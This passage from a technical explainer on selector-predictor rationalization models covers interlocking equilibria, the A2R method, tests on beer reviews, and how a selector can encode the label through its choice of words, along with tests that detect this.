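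L(βπ + (1 − β)π′, f) = β L(π, f) + (1 − β) L(π′, f)

Now let f be the best predictor for the mixture. The left side is then L\* of the mixture. On the right, the same f has to serve both policies, and a predictor trained for π alone does at least as well on π as this compromise does. The same holds for π′. Replacing the compromise with the two specialists can therefore only lower the right side:

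L\*(βπ + (1 − β)π′) ≥ β L\*(π) + (1 − β) L\*(π′)

The proof doesn't rely on any property of neural networks or cross-entropy, and it would hold for any loss that averages over masks.

The invented data from the previous section show the curve. If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, the tone matches the label with frequency r = 0.3 + 0.6p. A fully adapted predictor that receives only the tone has a loss equal to the binary entropy of r, −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). The last column of the table is for a predictor that can tell the sentences apart.

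| Share of sentence 1 (p) | Tone matches label | Loss with one rule for both sentences | Loss with a separate rule for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.943 | 0.840 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.744 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.675 |
| 2/3 | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

When the predictor applies one rule to both sentences, an even mixture gives a loss of 0.971 bits, while two predictors, each specialized for one sentence, would average 0.675. If the selector starts by always sending sentence 2, the loss rises as it sends sentence 1 more often, peaking at 1 bit when the share of reviews with sentence 1, p, reaches 1/3. The loss returns to its starting value only at p = 2/3. Gradient descent follows the loss downward, so from any p below 1/3 it moves the selector back to sentence 2.

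The slope of this curve is the selector's incentive in the game. At p = 0, the loss rises by 0.734 bits per unit of p, which equals the increase from 0.881 to 1.615 bits when the selector switches to sentence 1 and the predictor stays fixed. The two match because an already optimal predictor gains almost nothing by readjusting to a tiny change in p. The pair therefore stays locked onto the worse selection even if the predictor adapts perfectly at every step.

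A concave loss has its lowest points at the corners of the policy space, where the selector never randomises. This is useful for an explanation because the selection ends up definite. However, many corners can be local minima, and nothing distinguishes the best one from the rest. Concavity allows traps but doesn't guarantee them, since a trap requires a policy from which every small change raises the loss. In the variant where sentence 2 matches the label 60% of the time, the loss is also concave but falls all the way from 0.971 to 0.469.

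### When the predictor can tell the sentences apart

A straight line also counts as concave, and that limits how much the theorem explains. A flexible predictor that recognises the two sentences and keeps a separate rule for each has no compromise to make. The inequality in the proof becomes an equality, and the loss in the example is

L\*(p) = 0.469p + 0.881(1 − p) = 0.881 − 0.412p

This falls steadily as the selector shifts from sentence 2 to sentence 1. The line is straight only if the selector picks sentence 1 equally often in every kind of review. If the choice depends on the review, it can itself carry information about the label, and mixing two such policies can obscure the information each one carried. But for the simple choice between two sentences, the theorem implies no trap for a flexible predictor.

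Such a pair can still lock, as in the previous section, if the predictor hasn't been trained on sentence 1. The curve L\* doesn't show this obstacle because it is drawn for a predictor that has already adapted to each policy, even one that sends sentence 1 only once in a thousand reviews.

Exploration, which means sending some sentences at random, fixes this lack of practice. Suppose the selector picks one of the two sentences at random in a fifth of cases and otherwise sends sentence 2. The predictor then receives sentence 1 in a tenth of reviews. If the predictor has separate rules, training on those reviews will eventually bring its loss on sentence 1 down to only 0.469 bits, and the selector will switch to sentence 1.

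The same exploration fails when one rule has to cover both sentences. The best such rule gives a match a probability of 0.36, which leaves a loss of 1.391 bits for sentence 1 and 0.893 bits for sentence 2. More training doesn't help, because the rule is already the best compromise. Exploration would have to select sentence 1 in more than a third of all reviews to reverse the slope.

Real predictors probably fall between these cases. They can distinguish topics, but they use the same word vectors and hidden layers for all of them, so training on one sentence alters the predictions on another. Exploration also reaches each sentence less often in a real review than in the example. If a review has ten sentences and the selector picks at random one time in five, those random picks send any particular sentence in only 2% of cases. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*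 lists an exploration rate of 0.2 among its training settings, and RNP still locked onto the wrong sentence in several of its experiments.

More randomness isn't always better. Liu and colleagues tested the extreme case by training a predictor for 300 epochs on randomly chosen words from the appearance reviews, then freezing it and training a selector for another 300. In principle, the predictor should not have favored any selection over another, but the model didn't work at all. About 82% of the words in these reviews have nothing to do with appearance, so the predictor received mostly noise and learned very little.

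Exploring near the current selection did help. During training, Liu and colleagues dropped each selected word with a probability of 0.3 and replaced the dropped words with an equal number of random words from the rest of the review. Rationale F1 rose from 66.5% to 72.0% for appearance and from 51.2% to 59.9% for palate. The method relies on the right words being only a few changes away from the selected ones, which is plausible when the selector has selected half of the right sentence but much less plausible when it has selected a different sentence.

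### A2R: adding a predictor that reads everything

The 2021 paper's remedy, A2R ("attention-to-rationale"), adds a second predictor that uses soft attention. Soft attention multiplies each sentence by a weight instead of keeping one sentence and blanking out the rest. The weights α₁, …, α_T for the T sentences sum to one. If two sentences each have weight one half, the attention predictor receives both at half strength in the same input. RNP with p = 1/2 sends one sentence or the other and averages the two losses afterwards. The paper's argument for A2R depends on this difference, because only averaging before the prediction can make use of the upward curve of the loss function.

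Write L_a(α, f) for the loss of an attention predictor f, and L_a\*(α) for what remains after f has adapted. The paper proves that L_a\* is convex under three conditions:

- For every fixed predictor, L_a is strongly convex in α, which means that it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature μ.
- A predictor adapted to weights α′ loses at most (l/2) · (E‖α − α′‖)² when it has to work with weights α, compared with a predictor adapted to α.
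- μ is at least as large as l.

The proof runs parallel to the one for RNP. Using one predictor for a mixture of two sets of weights still has a cost compared with two specialists, but the second condition caps it. The first condition provides a gain from the curvature, and the third ensures that the gain covers the cost:

L_a\*(βα + (1 − β)α′) ≤ β L_a\*(α) + (1 − β) L_a\*(α′) − ½(μ − l) β(1 − β) E‖α − α′‖²

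These conditions are demanding. The first must hold for every predictor, but a predictor that ignores its input has the same loss for all weights, so its loss has no curvature. The curvature of cross-entropy also shrinks as predictions become more confident. For two classes, the curvature with respect to the score from which the predictor computes its probability p̂ is p̂(1 − p̂), which is 0.25 when p̂ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p̂ is 0.99. The paper concedes that some of its assumptions may be impossible to verify in practice.

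It therefore adds a special case with simpler assumptions. The predictor is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, and no two words in the vocabulary have vectors pointing in the same direction. A weight then changes only the length of a word's vector, so the predictor can recover every word whose weight isn't zero. From a mixture of two sets of weights, the predictor can recover every word it could recover from either set, so the mixture's loss is no higher than the lower of the two.

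This kind of convexity does not always guide training to the more informative sentence. In the two-sentence example, suppose that the two tones are independent once the label is known. A predictor that reads both sentences has a loss of 0.425 bits at every mixture, whether sentence 1 has 99% of the weight or 1%. The loss jumps only when one sentence's weight reaches zero, to 0.469 bits with sentence 1 alone or 0.881 with sentence 2 alone. Training can no longer get trapped at sentence 2, but it also has no slope to follow towards sentence 1. A less flexible predictor does create a slope, but it can lead towards the wrong sentence. The paper illustrates a case in which the best attention weights favour the less informative sentence.

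A2R therefore ties the two predictors together. The selector produces one set of weights, which serve both as attention weights for the new predictor and as the probabilities for drawing the mask. The mask determines the input of the ordinary predictor. Training then minimises two scores:

Ordinary predictor: L_r + λ · JS

Selector and attention predictor: L_a + λ · JS

L_r is the familiar loss on the rationale. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far apart the two predictors' label probabilities are and is zero when they agree. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments, and values from 0.1 to 2 work reasonably well. After training, A2R discards the attention predictor, so the final prediction again depends only on the selected words.

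The attention loss is flat, so the tie supplies the direction. If the ordinary predictor has learned a good rule for each sentence, its average divergence from a predictor that reads both is 0.011 bits on sentence 1 and 0.123 bits on sentence 2. The tie then favours sentence 1, which alone nearly reproduces the prediction from the whole text. But if the ordinary predictor has had too little training on sentence 1 and still predicts one half there, the divergence on that sentence is 0.164 bits, and the tie pulls towards sentence 2. While the weights are spread out, the random masks include both sentences, which should give the ordinary predictor the training it needs.

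Soft attention showed similar strengths and weaknesses in experiments on images. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) built each input from several small pictures. Only one of them, showing a car, a plane or a bird, determined the label. They compared soft attention with hard attention, whose loss averages over the pictures just as RNP's averages over sentences. To measure the incentive to select better, they fixed the share of attention on the right picture and calculated how much raising it slightly would lower the loss. Under hard attention, the incentive stayed small for a long time when the share was low, because the classifier was training mostly on irrelevant pictures. Under soft attention, it was strong early and almost vanished as the share grew, because the classifier could already find the right picture in the mixture.

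With twenty pictures per input, hard attention put its weight on the right picture and confidently predicted the right label in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 23.8% for soft attention and 38.2% for soft attention followed by hard attention. Some of hard attention's failure may be due to slow training rather than the pair locking onto a worse selection. Vashisht and Ramaswamy proved that, in a simplified linear model, hard and soft attention reach the same correct solution at different speeds.

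One could adapt their schedule to A2R by letting the attention predictor train freely at first and tightening the tie later. The A2R researchers tried a version of this, raising λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, and got slightly worse results in almost every setting.

### Two tests that provoke the lock

It is hard to tell on ordinary data whether interlocking caused a poor rationale. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* therefore modified the beer reviews to induce interlocking, in two tests where the selector picks one sentence per review. Both tests steer the pair toward the first sentence, which usually describes the beer's appearance. The words that people marked for aroma are in that sentence in only 0.5% of test reviews, and those for palate in 0.2%.

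Beer-Skewed gives the predictor a bad start by training it on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs. A fresh selector then joins it, and the pair trains as usual.

Beer-Biased starts normally but adds an easy clue to the label, a punctuation mark at the beginning of each review's first sentence. With probability α, a positive review gets a comma and a negative one gets a full stop. Otherwise, the review gets the other mark. This α is a single number, unrelated to the attention weights, and is set to 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8.

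The idea comes from *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), which added punctuation to film reviews to test whether a method leaves shortcuts out of its rationales. RNP selected the added marks in 78% of the test reviews. In Beer-Biased, the first sentence is instead meant to be easier to learn from but worse in the end, so that selecting it would be an inferior equilibrium rather than a fault in the payoff. This design depends on keeping the clue weak. A predictor that reads the right sentence is correct about 84% of the time, which is more accurate than relying on any of the marks.

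All figures in the table are percentages, and "first" is the share of test reviews in which the selector chose the first sentence.

| Test | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | RNP first | A2R accuracy | A2R F1 | A2R first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, aroma, 10 epochs | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 | 10.4 |
| Skewed, aroma, 15 epochs | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2 | 81.8 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
| Skewed, aroma, 20 epochs | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
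| Skewed, palate, 10 epochs | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9 | 82.8 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Skewed, palate, 15 epochs | 77.1 | 1.3 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Skewed, palate, 20 epochs | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 97.0 |
| Biased, aroma, 0.70 | 84.7 | 63.4 | 12.6 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Biased, aroma, 0.75 | 84.4 | 52.3 | 25.3 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Biased, aroma, 0.80 | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
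| Biased, palate, 0.70 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 24.3 | 83.5 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Biased, palate, 0.75 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
| Biased, palate, 0.80 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

RNP's outcome changes abruptly as the lure grows stronger. On palate, increasing the reliability of the mark from 0.70 to 0.75 raises the share of first sentences from 24% to 100%. A pair with two stable solutions should behave this way, because a small change near the boundary between them decides which one it reaches. A2R also gets worse, but gradually, and it finds the right sentence in a substantial share of reviews in every test except the hardest palate run.

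A developer who looked only at accuracy would have little warning of the failure. When the bias on aroma rises from 0.7 to 0.8, RNP's F1 falls from 63.4% to 3.4%, but its accuracy drops only 1.4 points, to 83.3%. That is still above the 80% that the mark alone can provide, so the predictor probably uses the rest of the first sentence as well. This makes the wrong solution nearly as good as the right one. A2R's accuracy of 85.8% suggests that the right solution still has the higher payoff, but accuracy isn't the loss, and the paper doesn't report the losses needed to check this.

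The accuracies in Beer-Skewed look less impressive given the class balance. Of the 8,740 validation reviews for palate, 6,740 are positive. If the accuracies were measured on these reviews, a predictor that always answered "positive" would reach 77.1%, more than RNP's 75.6% after 20 epochs of skewed training.

In the main tests on Beer-Biased, the annotated reviews carry no added marks. When the evaluation was repeated with the marks added, A2R's F1 at a bias of 0.8 fell from 53.2% to 51.5% on aroma and from 43.5% to 38.6% on palate. A2R therefore still relies on the clue, though far less than RNP does.

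These results show that A2R escapes more often, but they don't establish that convexity is the reason. The two methods also differ in how the selector learns. RNP's selector learns from the noisy policy gradient, while A2R's learns through the attention predictor, whose gradient is much more stable, according to the paper. A fair control would train RNP on its exact average loss. This takes little computation when the selector picks one sentence per review, because a review of ten sentences has only ten possible masks.

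The evidence for interlocking is weaker on unmodified reviews. When the researchers trained RNP on aroma or palate, it chose remarks about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs, which they regard as the start of interlocking. They did not see this on appearance. A2R's advantage is also larger on aroma, where F1 rises from 65.9% to 70.0%, and palate, where it rises from 51.0% to 58.0%, than on appearance, where it rises only from 72.8% to 72.9%.

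### The palate run that A2R could not rescue

After 20 epochs of skewed training on palate, A2R and RNP both have an F1 of 0.6%, and A2R selects the first sentence in 97% of reviews. To find out why, the researchers set λ to zero so that the selector learned from soft attention alone, which in theory has no interlocking problem. The F1 was still only 2.2%, and the selector chose the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews.

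The paper suggests that saturated gradients may keep the selector on the worse selection, but it doesn't measure them. A network saturates when training has pushed its values so far that small changes in the input barely affect the output. Cross-entropy has a similar effect on examples that the predictor already gets right. The gradient at the predictor's score is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, so if the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01 in size. After 20 epochs on first sentences, the predictor may have memorised so many of them that the selector receives almost no gradient that would move it to other sentences.

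A2R's architecture may also have contributed. Its two predictors share the network that encodes the text and differ only in their output layers. If the skewed training on descriptions of foam and colour shaped that shared network, the attention predictor may have been unable to extract much from the sentence about palate, even though it received the whole review.

Either way, the run shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee what happens in training. L_a\* is convex when the attention predictor has fully adapted to each set of weights, and a badly pre-trained predictor that no longer learns never fully adapts. The paper concludes that the failure may not count against A2R's ability to handle interlocking. That is fair if interlocking means only the concave loss, but the distinction matters little to someone who needs the right sentence. Sparse attention can also cause interlocking to return,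 because it can give a sentence a weight of exactly zero, and the paper notes that the predictor then stops learning from that sentence.

### Several rationales from one label

In *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022) studied the problem in models that produce several rationales at once. Their selector extracts five snippets from a beer review, ideally one each for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. Its only training label is the overall rating. They criticise A2R because it handles one aspect at a time, needs a tuned λ and cannot guarantee that the pair avoids the lock.

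Their method changes both the schedule and the objective. It uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the selector when snippets assigned to the same aspect have similar representations across reviews and snippets for different aspects have dissimilar ones. No human annotation is necessary, because the selector's own numbering of the snippets provides the groups. Training has three stages:

1. The selector and the predictor train together on the prediction loss and the contrastive loss.
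2. A newly initialised selector replaces the old one and trains on the contrastive loss alone, while the predictor stays frozen.
3. The selector stays frozen, and the predictor trains on both losses again.

The second stage has to use a different objective. If it froze the predictor and trained a new selector on the same prediction loss, the selector would return to the old selection, because the frozen predictor handles that selection best. Li and colleagues also note that freezing the predictor fixes the loss landscape and makes escape from the old selection even less likely.

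With short rationales, the average F1 over the five aspects rose from 34.4% under ordinary joint training to 46.5% under three-stage training, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. Most of the gain came from the overall impression, where F1 rose from 26.9% to 68.3%. F1 for taste fell from 33.2% to 27.5%. With longer rationales, the average improved only from 42.4% to 45.6%. The comparison for short rationales isn't entirely fair, because the three-stage model used long rationales in its first stage, and that alone may have given it a better predictor. Snippets are also matched to aspects after training, in whatever order gives the highest F1.

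Ruggeri and Signorelli object that the first stage is ordinary joint training, so the pair can lock onto a worse selection there and leave the second stage with a poor predictor. Their method trains a new predictor from scratch for every candidate selector. This amounts to evaluating L\*(π) directly, and it removes the advantage a selection gains when the predictor has already been trained on it. L\* still has hills, so they search among selectors with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates whole sets of parameters, instead of following the gradient.

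## How the choice of words can carry the label

Ruggeri and Signorelli's genetic search still looks for the selector with the lowest loss. That selector may rely on encoding, which means it conveys the label through its choice of words instead of their meaning.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which calls this failure "degeneration", gives a toy example in which the label is either 0 or 1 and the full text always determines it. The selector passes on only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. A predictor that checks the word's position is then right every time. In the paper's other example, the selector picks a full stop in positive beer reviews and a comma in negative ones. Nearly every review contains both marks, so neither is evidence about the beer.

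In both examples the selector has already classified the text, and the predictor only decodes the result. The limits on length and fragmentation don't prevent this. In a 150-word review, the selector can choose among 136 unbroken runs of fifteen words, and it needs only two of them to encode a binary label.

### A code with the highest payoff

With a small change to the invented two-sentence reviews, encoding beats the right selection. The tone of sentence 1 still matches the label in 90% of reviews, while the tone of sentence 2 now matches it in 70%. The two tones are independent given the label. The selector passes one sentence to the predictor, and the input identifies which one it is.

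If the selector always shows sentence 1, the loss is 0.469 bits, as before. Showing sentence 2 as well would add a little information. The two tones agree in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of reviews, and the label then matches sentence 1 with probability 0.63/0.66, or 95.5%. In the other 34%, the label matches sentence 1 with probability 0.27/0.34, or 79.4%. A predictor given both sentences would have a loss of 0.66 × 0.267 + 0.34 × 0.734 = 0.425 bits.

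The selector can reach the same 0.425 bits while showing only one sentence. It shows sentence 1 when the tones agree and sentence 2 when they disagree:

| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | What the predictor receives | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Pleasant | Sentence 1, pleasant | 95.5% |
| Unpleasant | Unpleasant | Sentence 1, unpleasant | 4.5% |
| Pleasant | Unpleasant | Sentence 2, unpleasant | 79.4% |
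| Unpleasant | Pleasant | Sentence 2, pleasant | 20.6% |

Each of the four kinds of review produces a different rationale, so the predictor can still tell them apart. But when it sees sentence 2, it has to predict the opposite of that sentence's tone. A pleasant remark there now points to a negative label, because the selector shows sentence 2 only when sentence 1 has the opposite tone.

No pair of networks can do better than 0.425 bits, since the selector computes the rationale from the text and can't add information to it. The code therefore has the highest possible payoff, which makes it an equilibrium. Even a perfect optimiser would end up at this code or an equally good one. Accuracy doesn't reveal the code, because it is 90% with or without it.

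Always showing sentence 1 can also be an equilibrium, but it is now the inferior one. Suppose the tones in a review disagree and the predictor has learned the ordinary meaning of both sentences. The expected loss is 0.805 bits for sentence 1 and 1.485 bits for sentence 2, so the selector keeps showing sentence 1. It would switch only if the predictor gave a match on sentence 2 a probability between 0.10 and 0.35, so the predictor would already have to treat that sentence's tone as evidence for the opposite label. The mechanism that kept the pair on a poor selection in the earlier examples keeps it on the good one here.

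Another code has the same loss without the reversed reading, which at least looks strange. The selector shows sentence 2 when the tones agree and sentence 1 when they disagree. A pleasant remark then always points to a positive label, so a person checking the rationales would probably notice nothing. Only the confidence is wrong. The predictor gives 95.5% for a sentence that supports 70% by itself, and 79.4% for a sentence that supports 90%.

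### One word can be enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a more general result for methods that train a selector and a predictor together. If the input always determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the penalty grows with every selected feature, then at the optimum the selector picks at most one feature. The proof uses the fact that an input with D features has D + 1 masks that select one feature or none, which is enough to give each class its own mask. The predictor can look up the class from the mask, so selecting more than one feature increases the penalty without improving the prediction.

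For a binary label, the selector could pass the predictor no words for one class and an arbitrary word for the other. When the label is uncertain, the mask can encode a probability. A 145-word review has 10,586 masks that select two words or fewer, enough to encode a probability to several decimal places.

Lei and colleagues' penalty on each selected word has the form the proof requires. The later penalty, which aims at a fixed share of words, doesn't push the selector towards a single word. This rules out the shortest codes, but a fifteen-word run can still start at any of 136 positions, so the selector can still encode the label by where it places the run.

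Jethani and colleagues found such a code in practice when they tested L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues, on images of handwritten digits. They allowed its selector one pixel out of 784. The predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy, against 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. Since the value of one pixel, dark or light, can't separate ten classes that well, the predictor must have used the pixel's position.

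### A selector that predicts the label first

Before an ordinary RNP selector can encode the label, it has to learn how to classify the text and how to signal the result. It learns both through the predictor's loss. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested a selector that does not need to learn classification. A separate classifier, trained in advance, predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives that prediction along with the text.

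The selector was given the likely label to improve the rationales. A long review contains many possible clues, and knowing the likely label might make it easier to pick the ones that support it. But the shared payoff doesn't require the selected words to support the label. In the two-sentence example, the best guess at the label is the tone of sentence 1. A selector that receives this guess can signal it by selecting either a comma or a full stop. That single character gives a loss of 0.469 bits, the same as showing sentence 1, so any penalty per selected word favours punctuation.

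The label-aware selector can't produce any mask that a sufficiently flexible ordinary selector couldn't, because the predicted label is itself computed from the text. The code is just easier to learn. The experiment on beer appearance shows the result, with precision measured when the selector picks 10% of the words and recall when it picks 20%:

| Selector | Accuracy at 10% | Precision at 10% | Accuracy at 20% | Recall at 20% |
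|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 82.05% | 86.14% | 83.88% | 79.98% |
| Label-aware | 87.10% | 68.37% | 87.50% | 59.63% |

A predictor given the full text reached 87.59% accuracy. The label-aware pair nearly matched it while selecting fewer of the right words, so accuracy rose as rationale quality fell.

In a harder version of the task, each text contained only the remarks about appearance, and the researchers trained an extra predictor on the words the selector had not chosen. RNP's selected words gave an accuracy of 81.4% and its unselected words 74.6%. For the label-aware selector, the figures were 87.0% and 85.8%. When words were selected at random, the unselected words gave 83.1%. The label-aware selector had therefore conveyed almost all the information about the label while selecting almost none of the words that carry it. Repeated clues in the reviews could partly explain this, but not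 why the words it left out predicted the label better than those left out by random selection.

One review compares a beer to swamp water and calls it cloudy, gross and full of sediment. The label-aware selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no" from this text. To fix this, the paper added an opponent, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words.

RNP can encode the label without this help. When the researchers limited the rationales in a separate test to about three pieces and 20% of the words, RNP mostly selected colours. From a positive review that praises a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only "dark-brown/black color". The paper suggests that the selector and predictor used one set of colour words for positive reviews and another for negative ones. Most reviews of appearance begin with the colour, so the selector usually has a colour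 word available.

Accuracy in that test was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. That is lower than we would expect from a code with the highest payoff. The paper's explanation is that the pair can settle on a code that fits the training reviews but fails on new ones. Colours may also carry some real information about how a beer looks, so part of the problem may be a weak selection. Finer labels seem to help. When the researchers trained RNP on the original ratings instead of two classes, 90.1% of the selected words were relevant, against 86.14% in the table.

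### How a full stop comes to predict the label

Liu and colleagues offered an account of where such codes come from in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They call a pattern T trivial if it is independent of the label in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). A full stop is a good example. The predictor, however, is not trained on the data as such. It is trained on what a particular selector g has picked, and there the same pattern can be informative:

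P(Y = 1 | Z = t, g) > P(Y = 1)

Suppose every review contains a full stop and half are positive. If the selector shows the full stop in 80% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, a review whose full stop appears in the rationale is positive with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The information comes from the selector's decision to show the full stop, not from the full stop itself, which every review contains.

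According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work overlooked this by treating the selected rationale-label pairs as a sample from the original data. They regard the result as a spurious correlation that the model adds, unlike shortcuts, which are already in the data. Cleaning the data can't remove it, and training can strengthen it. Once the predictor associates the full stop with positive labels, the selector lowers the loss by selecting it in more positive reviews and fewer negative ones.

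Their causal argument is that the selector's parameters depend on both the patterns and the labels it was trained on. Two independent causes become dependent when we condition on their common effect, here the trained selector. This describes how the association between patterns and labels arises during training. It persists on new reviews only if the selector's decision also depends on the rest of the text, which is the only source of information about a new review's label. If the selector decided whether to show the full stop by tossing a coin, the full stop would be uninformative, however the selector had been trained.

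### Random fragments: a code or memorisation?

To support the argument, Liu and colleagues trained a selector on the length and fragmentation penalties alone, so nothing in its training favored informative words. It selected 10% of each review, in what they treat as random fragments. They then trained a predictor to classify the aroma from these fragments. Its accuracy on the training reviews was about 95%, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the first predictor must have learned trivial patterns.

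The 58% probably understates how much information the fragments contain, because a predictor trained on complete reviews may fail on texts that are 90% blank even when the relevant words are present. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to any test that feeds masked inputs to a model trained on full ones. But the gap between 58% and 95% is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

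More importantly, the first predictor did much worse on the validation reviews. If the selector's choices had carried the label, they would have carried it on new reviews too, since the selector was the same. A code between two networks should generalise at least as far as the selector's ability to classify. This selector also had no training signal from the labels, so nothing would have led it to build a code.

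Memorisation explains the results better. An average aroma review has 144 words, so a 10% fragment has about fourteen, which is usually enough to identify one review among the 30,338 in the training set. The predictor can then store the label for each fragment. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor validation accuracy to overfitting on simple patterns. Shuffling the labels and training again would be a useful control. If accuracy on the training reviews still came near 95%, memorisation could explain that accuracy without any real association between fragments and labels.

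The experiment shows that high training accuracy is poor evidence that the selected words are informative, but it is weak evidence for encoding. The paper later introduces a trained attacker, a network that searches for selections that flip the prediction, which tests for encoding more directly.

### What counts as encoding

The examples so far rely on an intuition that a comma or a first word is too trivial to explain anything. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, replace this intuition with a statistical condition. Let v be a set of positions in the text and a the words found there. Let E_v be 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 if it picks any others. The selector encodes if, for some rationales that it produces with positive probability,

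Y is not independent of E_v, given X_v = a

Among all texts that have the words a at the positions v, some lead the selector to choose those words and others do not. If the label probabilities differ between these two groups, the choice carries information about the label. Puli and colleagues show that this happens only if the words do not already determine whether the selector picks them, and only if the label depends on whether it does.

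The two-sentence code meets both conditions. Of all reviews with a pleasant sentence 2, 70% are positive. That share is 20.6% when the selector shows the sentence and 95.5% when it doesn't. A selector that always shows sentence 1 can't encode the label, because its choice never varies.

Without encoding, the label probabilities given the rationale are the same as the probabilities given its words alone:

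p(Y | Z = (v, a)) = p(Y | X_v = a)

A reader can then take the words at face value, but that doesn't make them a good explanation. A selector that always selects the first comma does not encode, and neither does one that picks a word at random. The definition separates information in the words from information in the choice, and a rationale can fail if either is missing.

The choice of words can also carry the label when the selected words look reasonable. In a film review that reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a selector might base its decision on "not great" but show "terrible", which is more strongly associated with bad reviews. The word looks like a criticism of the film but describes the day. One feature can also determine which other feature matters, as in Jethani and colleagues' example of a patient with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of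 heart injury, makes a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can check the troponin level and pass on only the appropriate image. The predictor then infers the level from which image it receives.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the joint optimum leaves out such "control flow" features when the label follows a decision tree whose final branches use different sets of features. The selected features already identify the branch, so adding the feature that decided it would only increase the penalty. In their tests on synthetic data, where one feature always decided which others mattered, three jointly trained methods selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

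The researchers disagree on whether this is encoding. Jethani and colleagues list it as a separate problem, alongside selectors that transmit a prediction through the mask. Puli and colleagues count it as a form of encoding, because the choice of image changes the probability of death beyond what the image shows. Their classification seems better for the game, because in both cases the predictor uses information about the text that does not appear in the selected words. The two-sentence code works in the same way, though its sentences are not trivial.

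Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information in a way that its users would not expect. For example, the label may be encoded in the mask. The explanation may also rely on an arbitrary mapping from words to labels, such as commas for one class and full stops for the other, or a certain number of capital letters. Another example is a default class, which the predictor chooses whenever the rationale contains no sign of the other classes.

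They treat the "dominant selector" as a further failure. Their example is a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer's only disappointment is that the film is short. Suppose "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative labels in the training data than "disappointed" is, but the selector has learned from human examples not to show words like "Iran". It decides on "negative" because of "Iran", then passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The model is supposed to select and then predict, but here it predicts, selects and predicts again. By the statistical definition, this is ordinary encoding if the selector is more likely to show "disappointed" when "Iran" is also present.

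The two definitions differ on shortcuts. In the Beer-Biased test, the added comma or full stop was correlated with the label in the data. A selector that always picked the added mark would produce a Trojan, because no reader expects punctuation to decide the quality of a beer. But it would not encode, since its choice never varies, and by Liu and colleagues' definition the mark isn't trivial either. Encoding in the strict sense depends on the selector and the data, while a Trojan also depends on what people expect. The strict definition is easier to test, and it separates encoding from shortcuts, which need different remedies.

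### Tests based on the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg tested for encoding directly by training a new classifier to predict a model's decisions from the mask's zeros and ones, without the words. For RNP, the classifier was right on 69.1% of film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and on 41.4% of news articles, where guessing gives 25%. On a medical task with three classes, it was right 33.5% of the time, no better than chance. In a second test, the classifier received only the length of the selected text and counts of its capital letters and punctuation marks. For RNP on film reviews, it was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when it received the same counts for the full reviews.

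These results show that the masks contain information about the decisions but, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they don't prove that the predictor uses it. A mask can also be informative when the selector chooses words for their meaning rather than to signal the label. If angry reviewers put their complaints at the end, a selector that picks the complaints will pick late words more often in negative reviews. The same test also found a signal, though usually a weaker one, in FRESH, a method that trains the selector first and the predictor afterwards. Its selector can't have adapted to the predictor, so some of the signal arises without cooperation between them.

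The mask test can also miss encoding completely. In the two-sentence example, the tones agree in 66% of positive reviews and 66% of negative ones. The selector's choice of sentence therefore gives no information about the label unless it is combined with that sentence's tone. The test would give 50%, even though this code has the highest payoff in the game.

### Tests based on the words alone

Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X, which measures how well the selected words predict the label for a predictor that doesn't know the code. It trains a new predictor, the evaluator, on masks that keep or drop each feature at random with equal probability. Because these masks are independent of the text, they contain no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn from the features themselves. The evaluator then predicts labels from the selections being tested. If it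 is much less accurate than the original predictor, that is a sign of encoding.

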